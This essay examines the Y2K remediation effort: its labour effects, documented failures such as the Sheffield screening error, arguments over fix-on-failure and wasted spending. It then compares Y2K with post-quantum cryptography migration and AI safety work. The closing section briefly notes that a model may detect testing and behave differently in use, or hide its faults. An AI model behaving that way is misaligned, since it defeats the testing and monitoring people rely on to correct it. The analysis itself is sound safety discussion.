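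According to IDC, American Y2K spending fell by almost $24 billion between 1999 and 2000. If all that money had gone on wages, the drop would have removed the work of nearly 200,000 people. But there was other work, both on projects that companies had postponed during Y2K and at internet companies, which were hiring.

One programmer's pay shows that demand for contractors did not collapse when the Y2K work ended. Salon (2001) describes a contractor it calls Michael, who earned $60 to $75 an hour in about 1997 and $100 an hour just before Christmas 1999. In May 2000 he was still earning $89 an hour when an internet company offered him $110,000 a year and share options. He lost that job at the end of February 2001, 14 months after the rollover. Salon does not say whether he had worked on Y2K.

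Computing employment more broadly also fell in 2001. The Information Technology Association of America counted 10.4 million computing workers in 2000 and 9.9 million in 2001, a drop of 5%, according to InternetNews' *A Dearth in Demand for IT Professionals*. Many companies cut technical support staff first, while programmers remained in demand throughout the year. If the end of Y2K had been the main cause, programmers should have been among the first to lose their jobs, and most of the losses should have come in 2000. eWEEK did report that the market for contract programmers had suddenly shrunk, but by then investors had stopped funding many of the internet companies that had been hiring.

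Y2K may still have made the slump worse. A company that had bought new computers in 1999 had less reason to buy more in 2000 or 2001, which would have hurt sales and jobs at its suppliers. The employment figures cannot show how large this effect was, because they count people by occupation, not by project. A COBOL programmer who moved from date repairs to ordinary maintenance would be counted as a programmer before and after the move. To measure the effect of Y2K, a researcher would need to follow people who had worked on it and compare them with similar programmers who had not.

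Retraining is even harder to trace, because nobody seems to have counted how many COBOL programmers learned newer skills or found work through them.

### What organisations kept and what they closed

The inventories were probably the most useful thing left over. Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete list of its computer systems before Y2K. GAO reported that the Environmental Protection Agency now had one, which also covered its equipment and software licences. The housing department had recorded how its systems connected to each other and to outside organisations, and had already used these records in several other projects. Inventories soon go out of date if nobody maintains them. GAO also did not check the agencies' accounts of what they had learned.

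In the summer of 2000, a supplier warned International Paper, which owned a paper mill in Franklin, Virginia, about faulty circuit boards. The fault had nothing to do with dates, but AP's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* (2000) reported that supervisors at the mill used their Y2K surveys to find the boards quickly throughout the plant.

Many organisations also documented their old systems for the first time, according to the Senate committee. The State Department kept its Y2K test plans for future changes to its programs, along with new procedures for approving and recording those changes. Such procedures could prevent the undocumented private copies that had made many Y2K repairs difficult. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* quoted Harris Miller, president of the Information Technology Association of America, as saying that many companies had also combined programs or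 got rid of ones they did not need. Miller represented the companies that had sold much of the Y2K work, but his claim is plausible because an inventory of programs would have made this easier.

Computing managers also gained influence. Thomas reports that more companies appointed a chief information officer who answered to a main board director. Almost ten years after Y2K, Slate credited it with raising technology managers' standing. Companies were coming to depend more on computers and the internet, so some of these appointments would probably have happened without Y2K.

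Governments closed most of the special bodies they had created. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close the next day. The $50 million coordination centre in Washington shut in March, and by December George W. Bush's presidential transition team was using its offices. Some working relationships lasted longer. AP found that international Y2K planners were still in regular contact that December. GAO reported that federal officials were copying the Y2K partnerships between government and industry to share warnings about attacks on computer networks. Two centres for sharing these warnings were running by mid-June 2000, one for financial services and one for telecommunications.

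## Whether the effort was needed

Most computers worked normally on 1 January 2000, which could have been because the repairs succeeded or because there had been little to repair. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to look at the faults that teams found in time, the failures that happened anyway, and the experience of people who had done little to prepare.

### Faults that teams found in time

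Thomas lists several serious faults that teams found before the rollover, some much better sourced than others. One of the better-sourced cases is Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile. He cites a December 1998 report in The Times that the Ministry of Defence had admitted to a date fault in the equipment that activates the missiles, which would have made the system useless. The fault was probably real, because a ministry has little reason to invent a weakness in its own air defences, but Thomas does not explain why the equipment needed the date.

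The evidence for the Swedish reactor is weaker. Thomas says that in mid-1998 a nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and that they failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. His only source is a website, and he names neither the utility nor the reactor. Shutting down is the safe way for a reactor to fail, so a fault like this would probably have reduced the electricity supply without endangering anyone.

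Thomas heard about the error on BP's oil platforms from his own consultants. They had found it themselves, but they were also describing the value of their own work. Thomas does not say what the error was.

The fault in Visa's card terminals was less dramatic but is better documented. According to a newspaper report that Thomas quotes, Visa estimated in early 1997 that 1.3 million outlets worldwide could not handle cards expiring in 2000. About one in ten terminals did not accept the cards. Nobody had to set a clock forward to find this fault, because banks were already issuing such cards and shops were rejecting them.

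These cases show that some date faults could have done real damage, but not how common such faults were, because people remember and retell the most striking cases.

### Failures after midnight

The failure with the gravest known consequences happened at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. It is also the best documented, because an official inquiry investigated it. Chozos reconstructs the events from the inquiry's report in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*. The hospital's laboratory used a program, written there 12 years earlier, to estimate each pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The program started with the risk for a woman of her age and adjusted it using her blood tests. Most centres offered a further test to women whose risk was above a cut-off between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. From January 2000 the program got the women's ages wrong.

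Suppose a woman's age gave her a risk of 1 in 150 and her blood tests left it unchanged. Her doctor would offer the further test. If the program used a much younger age, with a starting risk of 1 in 1,000, the same blood tests would put her well below the cut-off, with no visible sign of error in her result.

The laboratory classified 158 high-risk women as low-risk. According to Chozos, two of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports four births, two abortions and 150 wrong results, out of 4,000 women tested at nine hospitals. Both accounts draw on the same inquiry, and neither explains the difference. Thomas writes that nine hospitals used the program, but one laboratory seems to have served all nine. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* reported that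 no other British hospital used the software for this purpose.

A senior nurse at another hospital noticed by mid-January that too few high-risk results were coming back. She telephoned the laboratory at least three times, once about a woman whose age alone should have put her in the high-risk group. A member of staff checked with the colleague who had done the program's Y2K tests, was told that all was well, and did not log the call. A midwife at a third hospital also telephoned that spring, without success. In May, laboratory staff corrected two women's dates of birth and saw that the risk figures did not change. Finding and fixing the fault took 37 minutes once somebody examined the software.

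The laboratory's Y2K tests had missed the fault, and staff then trusted those tests over the nurse. The Sheffield case is therefore good evidence that date faults could hurt people, but not that remediation prevented such harm.

A faulty repair caused the Pentagon's loss of satellite data at the rollover. At a briefing on 13 January (DoD, 2000), the Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon explained that engineers had tested the Y2K fix in sections but never from end to end, because a full test would have meant stopping the system. The sections did not work together. The fault was in the processing of data on the ground, not in the satellites. Staff had a manual substitute running that night at about half the normal capacity, and they raised it to about 90% over the next two days.

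According to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*, the Chicago Tribune reported that the satellites had been all but blinded for nearly three days, while Bacon said the outage lasted only a few hours. The accounts differ partly because the complete outage lasted hours but the regular system did not return until the night of 2 January. The Pentagon admitted the failure, so it certainly happened. Bacon's claim that its effect was insignificant is much weaker evidence, because he had a reason to play it down and no outsider could check.

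Most other reported failures were small. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published a long list, but warned that it could not verify every incident or confirm that Y2K was the cause. Medicare payments worth $50 million arrived a day late, and the Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch computers and worked by hand until 19 January. Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but the web page he cites no longer exists. The committee's list records faults at nuclear plants in the United States, Japan, Russia and Spain but mentions no reactor shutdowns in those countries, so the 15 shutdowns are doubtful.

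Fox Business's *Y2K: The good, the bad and the crazy* reports IDC's later estimate that Americans still spent $13 billion fixing minor problems in 2000 and 2001, about a tenth of what IDC thought they had spent on preparation.

### Quiggin's case for waiting

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepts that the work prevented some fairly minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. He had made similar arguments in the Australian press in 1999, so he was not relying on hindsight.

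He argues that computers make mistakes all the time and people have learned to cope. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers add independent backups or make the equipment fail safely. Level-crossing gates, for example, drop shut when they lose power. Date calculations are notoriously error-prone, so a competent designer would not let anything vital depend on them. Every leap year since the 1960s must have produced wrong dates, yet nobody had heard of serious trouble. An embedded system that needed the right date would already have failed when somebody changed its battery.

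He therefore recommends fix on failure for most systems, which means repairing them only after they go wrong, as with other software errors. The exceptions are a few mission-critical systems that have to respond continuously to new data, such as an aircraft's navigation system.

As evidence, Quiggin notes that Italy and eastern Europe had done far less than the English-speaking countries but had little trouble. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also had little trouble. There had been few problems in 1999 either, although many systems were already handling dates in 2000.

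His general points about engineering are too optimistic. The Australian aluminium plant that shut down because of a leap-year error had a control system that depended critically on a count of days. Chrysler's test locked people in and out of a factory. Designers sometimes made important equipment depend on dates, though the low failure rates found in late 1999 suggest they rarely did. His evidence about what happened is harder to rebut.

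### What a quiet 1999 could show

An earlier draft of *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) cites GartnerGroup's forecast that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of 2000. On these figures, 2000 would have about twice as many failures as 1999. Quiggin knew of no reported failure of a critical system in 1999, so he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even if everyone stopped making repairs.

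Probability theory can help judge how strong this inference is. Let N be the expected total number of serious failures. If 35% of them occur in 1999, the average for that year is 0.35N. If the failures are independent, the chance of none in 1999 is e^(−0.35N), where e is about 2.718.

| Serious failures expected in all (N) | Expected in 1999 | Chance of none in 1999 | Expected from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
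| 2 | 0.7 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 17% | 3.25 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3% | 6.5 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.1% | 13 |

A year without serious failures would be strong evidence against a total of 20 and fairly strong evidence against ten. It would not rule out five, three of which would still be to come. Zero could therefore be the best single estimate while a handful remained quite possible. The result also depends on the forecast. GartnerGroup elsewhere expected only a quarter of errors to occur in 1999, which would raise the chance of seeing none that year, if there were ten in total, from 3% to 8%.

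The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions that nobody had repaired anything and that every serious failure became public. Suppose that, without repairs, there would have been 100 serious failures, 35 in 1999 and 65 later. Sensible teams repair the systems that will fail first, so by the start of 1999 they might have prevented 90% of the 1999 failures but only half of the later ones. That leaves 3.5 failures in 1999 and 32.5 later. If only half of the 1999 failures become public, people will hear about 1.75 on average, and there is a 17% chance that they will hear about none, even with more than 30 serious failures still ahead.

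Early repairs reduced the failures in 2000 as well as those in 1999, as Quiggin could point out, but the two-to-one ratio holds only if teams fixed the same proportion of faults in each group. In the example, the ratio becomes more than nine to one.

Some equipment could not have given any warning in 1999, because a controller that reads only today's date would not encounter the year 2000 until the rollover. Forecasting programs handle future dates, so they could fail earlier. GartnerGroup's chart, which the Senate committee reprinted, marks a separate spike for embedded systems.

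Two of Quiggin's other examples have a similar problem. On his blog, 25 years after the rollover, he pointed out that GPS had reset its internal calendar smoothly in August 1999. But he also agreed that fixing GPS had been important, so its success is weak evidence about systems that nobody had fixed. Writing as John Q (2009), he noted in *An echo of Y2K* that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs, and that none had serious problems. But their accounting systems had the earliest deadline, so managers had good reason to repair them first.

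Quiggin quotes the President's Council as saying that more than 70% of surveyed companies had already had Y2K faults before the rollover, and that the public knew about almost none of them. The lack of public reports is therefore weaker evidence that faults were rare. But under-reporting also supports Quiggin's claim that companies could fix faults without much disruption, since they had evidently done so with these.

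### Italy, Russia and South Korea

People who wanted more repairs had predicted trouble in other countries. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000 advised British travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the rollover. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some countries. Such warnings proved unnecessary, which is a good reason to distrust similar forecasts of what would have happened at home without the repairs.

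It is less clear how little these countries had done. Quiggin relies on BBC reporting for Italy, and The Conversation, which defends the Y2K effort, repeats without figures the claim that South Korea and Russia did little. Neither cites records from the three governments showing which systems they had repaired. The table gives information from other sources. The failures come from the Senate committee's unverified list, except the South Korean numbers, which come from Thomas.

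| Country | What is known about preparation | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | National committee first met in February 1999; IDC put spending that year at $2.5 billion | Court computers in Naples and Venice; a court in Bari erased its 1999 data; problems in 20 small towns |
| Russia | Spent less per person than the United States, according to most analysts | Telephone switches; management systems at a nuclear plant; a boiler pump that heated the homes of 8,900 people |
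| South Korea | Said to have done little, without figures | Heating for about 900 families; hospital registration; 170 court summonses dated 1900 |

Some of these incidents may have had nothing to do with dates. Boiler pumps, for example, also break down in other Russian winters. The Italian and Korean court errors look much more like Y2K faults, but they were only a nuisance.

Italy is the best test because it is a rich country with many computers and there is a figure for its spending. In 1999 it spent $97 per telephone line, half the American figure, but Americans had already been spending heavily for years. IDC's total for American spending, $134 billion, works out at about $780 per line. Italy spent an eighth as much per line if it spent nothing outside 1999, and half as much if its spending was spread over the years as America's was. The true figure is probably between the two, which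 is considerably less than the United States spent but still a meaningful amount.

Barton, in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*, reports that Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, objected to comparisons with countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam because those countries depended much less on technology. The objection is reasonable for those three, but Quiggin answers that it would be absurd to say the same of Italy. He adds that less advanced countries should have suffered more, because they were more likely to be running old software. That goes too far, since a country may have old computers but few of them, and may still have clerks who know how to do the work by hand.

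The International Y2K Cooperation Center argued that countries' spending differed much less than it seemed once adjusted for their number of automated systems, but its own figures hardly support this. Adjusted spending still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a ratio of about 160 to one. The center attributed the gap partly to greater dependence on computers in the countries that spent most, but Bulgaria spent little and avoided disaster, which still supports Quiggin's argument.

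### What late starters gained

Countries that began late benefited from work that the early ones had paid for. The center reports that nobody knew at first where in power plants, telephone systems or lifts the faulty chips might be. Once others had tested this equipment, late starters could check only the few places where serious faults had turned up. Better tools also made software repairs cheaper, though probably not as cheap as the pennies per line that the center and Thomas describe. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and pressed local suppliers to do the same.

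Suppose ten countries use the same 1,000 models of industrial controller, and testing one model costs $10,000. The first country spends $10 million and finds that five models are faulty. Each of the other nine then needs to check only those five, for $50,000. They can spend so little only because they have the first country's results, so their low spending does not show that the first country wasted its money. But if the second country also tests all 1,000 models, it wastes nearly $10 million.

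Quiggin asks why Australia did not copy the countries that waited. That might have been the cheaper policy for Australia alone, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the patches and publish the test results. He also finds it inconsistent to claim both that owners had to check every device individually and that latecomers had safely skipped most of the tests, and he has a point. If two controllers of the same model could contain different chips, as the Senate committee had said early in 1999, the first country's results would have been less useful to the others, so the committee could not consistently make both claims.

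Late starters also used cheaper repairs. The committee believed that most fixes abroad were clock rollbacks, and it listed Iraq's system for exporting oil by pipeline as an example. Countries that relied on rollbacks had therefore done something about the problem. But if a rollback could keep a system going for years, the owner of a similar system in Britain or America might have managed with one too.

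The committee's other explanation was that many failures went unreported. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's website showed no incidents for 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, although reliable news services had reported some in each. According to Deseret News, Senator Bennett told the Senate that people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment and that some had later denied problems his committee knew about.

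Hidden failures are evidence that the fault was widespread, but usually not that it was dangerous, because a serious failure such as a national power cut is much harder to hide than a wrong invoice. Sheffield is the important exception, because a serious failure there went unnoticed for almost five months, even by the people responsible.

### When waiting was cheaper

Fix on failure saves money mainly on systems that turn out not to need fixing. Suppose an office has 1,000 pieces of equipment that cost $50 each to check, and only one has a date fault. Checking them all costs $50,000. If the office waits, it pays only to repair or replace one machine, perhaps after a day's inconvenience.

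A COBOL payroll program that subtracts two-digit years, by contrast, is almost certain to go wrong. Its owner will have to repair it before or after it fails, so waiting saves much less. The owner might avoid some testing by waiting and correcting only the lines that cause trouble, but would then have to make the changes in a hurry while employees wait for their pay. Quiggin's policy therefore works best for office equipment and worst for the old business software that first raised concern about Y2K.

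Whether the effort was needed also depends on how many failures would have come at once. Quiggin rightly stressed that they would be spread over time. But if GartnerGroup was right that 10% would come on 1 January and 55% during the rest of 2000, the first day would still have brought as many failures as 66 average days later that year. Another version of the forecast spread the 10% over two weeks. The daily rate would then have been about five times the later one, which repair firms might have managed. Koskinen's warning about a long line of customers waiting for help was reasonable under the one-day forecast but less so under the two-week one.

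Most small businesses seem to have managed without fixing their systems in advance. The President's Council had little information about America's 23 million small firms, but it received few reports of failures among them. Quiggin concludes that they had used "fix on failure", repairing systems only when they failed, and that larger organisations could have done the same for most systems.

There were failures, though. According to Deseret News, 15% of small businesses in France and 5% of private firms in Britain reported problems. The Senate committee's list includes a small trucking firm in Portland that could not open its accounts because it had not upgraded its accounting program. Shops that had not installed a free update to their payment software charged some customers more than once.

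These firms could fix on failure because the software company had already written an update for them to install. The Conversation argues more broadly that patches distributed worldwide protected people who did not prepare. The argument applies well to a firm that bought all its software off the shelf, but much less to a bank that had written millions of lines of its own code, because no supplier was going to send it a patch.

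Waiting to fix a program until it fails also works only if somebody notices the failure. The trucking firm knew at once that it could not open its accounts, but the Sheffield laboratory's program kept producing plausible numbers. It caused months of harm before it was repaired, although the repair took less than an hour. Quiggin exempts systems that have to run continuously, such as aircraft navigation, but this does not cover the Sheffield program, which could have been stopped. A better exemption would also cover systems whose errors are both harmful and hard to see.

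### How much money was wasted

Soon after the rollover, IDC estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion. Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers* gives the range as $66 billion to $76 billion, including up to $41 billion in the United States. IDC had interviewed 10,000 organisations in 17 countries. Its estimate covered extra staff over the New Year weekend, contingency planning and overspending on repairs.

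The $70 billion that IDC considered wasted is about 22% of its estimate of worldwide spending, and the $41 billion for the United States is about 31% of its American total. Supporters of the effort found IDC's figures insulting, yet the figures imply that roughly two-thirds or more of the money was well spent. Quiggin's claim that most of it was wasted is much stronger, and no comparable estimate supports it.

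IDC's figures are not very reliable either. It judged what would have happened with less spending partly by looking at Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, the comparison Logan objected to. It also had a reputation to defend, because it had told clients for two years that Y2K would not be catastrophic. It is also odd to count all the standby staff as waste. According to Hoffman and King, American employers paid about $2.7 billion to people who sat in command centres with little to do, but that money was not wasted if the risk of failures justified having them on duty.

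Logan similarly compared critics to someone who regrets buying fire insurance because the house did not burn down. The comparison shows that the quiet outcome alone does not prove the spending was wasted, but it does not show that the amount spent was reasonable. A homeowner who pays half the value of the house each year for fire insurance has overpaid, whether or not there is a fire.

Leon Kappelman, a Y2K specialist at the University of North Texas, argued that Y2K work wasted less than computer projects normally do. About a quarter of computer projects deliver nothing, he wrote, and a quarter of IDC's total for worldwide spending would be almost $71 billion, well above the $41 billion wasted. But the $41 billion was American waste alone. A quarter of the American total of $134 billion is about $34 billion, so by his own test American waste was above normal. Worldwide waste was about average.

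John Gantz, who led IDC's study, called the overspending a "hype tax" and told Computerworld that politicians, the media and consultants had given Y2K a life of its own. Thomas, who had sold Y2K services, agrees that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to some extent. His admission is fairly convincing because it goes against his own interest. He also thinks some exaggeration was necessary to make people act, but it would have been hard to limit its effect to the people who needed to act.

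Quiggin gives consultants a smaller part, arguing that they took advantage of an existing worry and that incentives inside organisations mattered more. If a manager proposed in 1998 to leave minor systems alone and was right, the organisation would save some money and soon forget about it. If one system failed, the manager would be blamed and the organisation might be sued. A manager who had everything checked ran almost no risk, because people would credit the checks for a quiet New Year. These incentives could lead an organisation to spend too much even if its managers were honest.

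He thinks this also explains why English-speaking countries spent the most, since their legal systems rely more on lawsuits. People who predicted total collapse made matters worse, because officials with expensive programmes could see themselves as the sensible middle between the alarmists and the sceptics.

The same incentives affected how officials judged the result. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the government's 17-page final report did not compare costs and benefits. The Senate committee found that the American effort had been justified, but it had spent nearly two years urging people to make it. It reasoned that the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 made inaction look too dangerous. That justifies the decision to start, but not all the spending later in 1999, when the committee had already learned that embedded systems failed far less often than people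 had feared.

### The fault, the whole bill and the last dollar

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the fault was real, whether the whole effort was worth its cost, and whether people should have stopped sooner.

The fault was real. Visa's terminals rejected valid cards, the Sheffield program miscalculated women's ages, and old business programs made reproducible errors when subtracting dates. On his blog, Quiggin accepts that Y2K was "a big deal" for programmers in large organisations with mission-critical systems that needed correct dates, and that their repairs succeeded.

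Whether the effort was worthwhile depends on what would have happened without it. The American bill of about $100 billion equalled just under four days of national output in 1999. To lose that much, half the economy would have had to stop for about eight days, which seems unlikely even if nobody had repaired anything. But errors in loan records, payrolls and benefit payments would have continued until somebody corrected the programs, so much of the repair bill was unavoidable. If two-thirds of it was unavoidable, doing the work in advance had to save only about a day and a third of output to break even. Nobody has measured the unavoidable share, but the saving needed is small enough that the effort as a whole was probably worthwhile in countries that depended heavily on old business software.

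It was also possible to expect little disruption and still approve of the spending. In 1999 the computer scientist Peter Norvig predicted minimal to minor disruption, and said that $100 billion of upgrades would pay for themselves within three years by moving companies onto internet-based systems. On that view, the benefit came largely from modernisation, which companies could have bought without a Y2K programme.

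Some of the spending was almost certainly not worthwhile. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mainly published reports and had no systems that depended critically on dates, yet the recommended checks included even its microwave ovens. A programmer who replied to his post recalled filling in a Y2K compliance report for a calculator program that never used the date. These are anecdotes, but they fit the incentives Quiggin describes and the unnecessary upgrades that Thomas says suppliers forced on customers.

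A programme can waste a lot of money and still be worthwhile. Suppose a company spends $10 million on Y2K. The first $6 million repairs systems whose failure would have cost $50 million, and the other $4 million prevents only $2 million of damage. The company is $42 million better off than if it had done nothing, but would have been $44 million better off if it had stopped at $6 million. Thomas tends to argue from spending like the first $6 million, and Quiggin from spending like the other $4 million.

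They still disagree about how much of the spending belonged in each part. Thomas wrote in 2017 that Y2K was a near miss and its remediation a major success. Twenty-five years after the rollover, Quiggin wrote that hardly anyone had changed their mind, and that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or what other policies would have cost.

The most useful evidence would compare similar organisations, or parts of the same one, that did and did not make repairs. In a reply to Quiggin's 2009 post, an anonymous commenter who had worked on repairs wrote that a single part of their organisation had refused to take part and had collapsed at New Year, with several days of serious consequences. Nobody can check the story, and one case would prove little anyway. But governments could have collected hundreds of such accounts in early 2000, when the records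 were fresh and the people who had made the decisions were still in their jobs.

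## What Y2K can and cannot teach about an AI emergency

Some people who work on AI safety expect a crunch time, a short period of unusually urgent safety work before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI companies and governments might then want to move thousands of extra people into safety work, as organisations moved people into date repair for Y2K. How well this would go depends on how closely safety work resembles date repair.

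### The case for copying Y2K

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, draws a hopeful comparison between Y2K and alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its author, who works on programming tools, had watched a talk by Martyn Thomas and saw Y2K as a disaster that people noticed in time and prevented. Small failures, such as Mary Bandar's invitation to join a class of four-year-olds, gave early warning. Tests like Chrysler's showed what would happen if nobody acted. Auditors and Visa then pressed companies to act, and the failures that remained did not spread from system to system.

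The post compares Y2K mainly with COVID-19 and mentions AI only briefly, as a problem the author hopes will go more like Y2K. Calling Y2K a success also assumes that the effort was needed, which is disputed.

The author suggests several reasons why Y2K went better than COVID. Anyone could set a clock forward and see how their own systems would behave. Y2K also had an end date and no opponent, since no new variant of the fault would appear after a bank had repaired its programs. The author also considers whether it helped that specialists could do the work, but notes that many ordinary owners were involved too. In June 1998, for example, the building company Bovis warned the owners of 870 buildings that their heating, alarms and other systems might fail.

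The clock test probably mattered more once auditors and customers started asking for proof. British companies could have set their clocks forward at any time, yet in early 1997 most still had no budget for an audit. One commenter's view that the test must have been the decisive factor therefore seems too strong.

Another reply stressed that companies had about three years to budget and hire for Y2K, and that each system needed only a few days or weeks of work. COVID, by contrast, left about three weeks to decide on measures that everyone then had to keep up indefinitely. A reader disputed the estimate of days or weeks, quoting Thomas's account of how Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar and local hotels for its consultants on General Motors' European systems alone. The job was bigger than the reply suggested, but each owner still mostly paid for it once.

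### A current repair with no known date

The switch to post-quantum cryptography resembles Y2K remediation, except that nobody knows the deadline. Banks, websites and software suppliers rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets a computer check who signed a file. The common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve but a large enough quantum computer could. NIST has published replacements that rely on different problems. Organisations have to find where their systems use the old methods and replace them with the new ones.

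Experts disagree about when such a quantum computer will exist. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) cites predictions of 10 to 20 years. Daly (2026) reports in *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K* that researchers had expected it to need millions of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but that a group at the California Institute of Technology cut the estimate in 2026 to between 10,000 and 20,000. IBM expects to reach that size as early as 2029 or 2030.

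AI has now made the date even harder to predict. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. They had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods. Both had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish by the end of June 2027, less than seven months after the statement, and to switch critical systems earlier.

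The statement does not name the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on a discovery and advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that National Security Agency (NSA) guidance allows larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap where owners cannot upgrade yet. The two are compatible if Prince was describing what to replace and the NSA what to do in the meantime. The stopgap resembles windowing, which also postponed the problem without removing the fault.

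The rest of the official advice resembles Y2K work. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the NSA told organisations to inventory their public-key methods, update what they could and triage equipment they could not patch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but set no common date.

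| Who | Target | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US national security buyers | 1 January 2027 | All new purchases |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Their own systems |
| Google | 2029 | Its own systems |
| US federal agencies | 2030 and 2031 | Keys, then signatures, in the most important systems |
| US federal agencies | 2035 | Everything else |

The federal dates come from Matishak and Martin. Otto reports that a presidential order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which may be a simplified account of the same order.

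Planning is possible without a known deadline. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs four years to switch encryption methods. A record sent just before the switch is complete must stay secret until 24 years from now, so the hospital is already late if anyone can break the old methods before then. Mortgage lenders faced a similar problem with Y2K, because their programs had to handle dates in 2000 decades before the rollover.

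Officials can also set their own deadline. OMB's March 1999 target was artificial, and agencies came close to meeting it, but they knew the real deadline was nine months later. If Anthropic or OpenAI misses its 2027 target, there may be no visible consequence, which makes the target easier to postpone.

The need for secrecy is another difference. During Y2K, equipment owners saved time by publishing which equipment had failed their tests, and this could not make the date faults worse. Publishing a weakness in cryptography could help an attacker before owners had replaced the vulnerable systems. Owners therefore have to act partly on trust, and can't run a test like Chrysler's to see the danger for themselves.

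The replacement is also less certain than a four-digit year. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. The research does not break the standards, but Otto quotes the company as being "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Outside cryptographers who reviewed the work advised everyone to continue switching, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. An owner may have to switch more than once, so the NSA's guidance stresses making cryptography easy to replace.

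Progress so far looks like the early years of Y2K. GAO found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out three basic preparations, partly because they lacked cryptography expertise, inventory processes and testing plans. The findings may be out of date, since GAO gave the government a confidential version in September 2025. A Gartner analyst told Daly that only about 15% of the companies the firm works with had set aside money and begun.

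Daly raises the possibility of repairs on a scale not seen since Y2K, but uses GartnerGroup's forecast for the cost of Y2K. The top of that forecast is about twice the best-supported estimate of actual spending.

### How AI safety work differs

In AI safety, both the date of an emergency and the repair it would require are uncertain. Some researchers think crunch time has already begun, while others doubt that there will be one. Suppose a company needs a year to train safety staff, and an emergency is equally likely to begin at any time in the next five years. The company has an 80% chance of being ready if it starts training now, but a 50% chance if it waits 18 months. But starting early could mean paying people for years before the emergency comes, whereas Keane knew in 1996 roughly when its trainees would be most useful.

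Y2K programmers knew what a correct date looked like. AI developers can train a model on human judgements of its answers, monitor what it does and restrict what it can access. These methods reduce bad behaviour, but nobody has shown that they would keep a much more capable system doing what people intend. Researchers disagree about whether steadily improving these methods will be enough. If it will, extra engineers could help at once, but if the problem needs a new idea first, most of them would be stuck waiting, like Y2K contractors who needed the one employee who understood the system.

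The same disagreement affects views on how much work can wait. Some people expect early failures to be small and visible enough for developers to correct as they go, which is a form of fix on failure. Others expect a capable system to hide its faults or do irreversible damage. Fix on failure depends on somebody noticing the fault in time, as the Sheffield screening errors showed.

It is also harder to test whether the work has succeeded. Developers can give a model thousands of tasks and look for dangerous behaviour, but a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave differently in use. A payroll program run with its clock set forward could not detect the test. Some researchers hope to check a model's internal workings directly, but others doubt that those methods will be reliable in time.

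Some of the work would be easy to split among teams. One team could protect the files that contain a trained model while another builds monitoring tools and a third tests whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Judging whether the model as a whole can be trusted is much harder to divide. Teams also need access to the model, and only a few companies have the most advanced ones. There would be fewer owners to persuade than in Y2K, but also fewer places to put people. Letting in thousands of newcomers quickly would repeat the risk the FAA took when it gave unvetted contractors its air traffic code.

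Y2K employers could draw on a large software workforce, and many of those workers could learn date repair fairly quickly. AI safety is a much smaller speciality. The largest group it could recruit from is probably the engineers who make AI systems more capable, who often work at the same companies as safety researchers. People disagree about how many of these engineers could do useful safety research, though building tests and securing systems are closer to their usual work.

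Moving those engineers from capability work to safety would copy what most Y2K employers did when they moved programmers to date repair. The delay to other projects was a drawback for those employers, but delaying capability work could itself be useful, because it would leave more time before the dangerous systems arrived. An AI company that did this alone might fall behind its competitors, so it would have much more reason to agree if they did the same.

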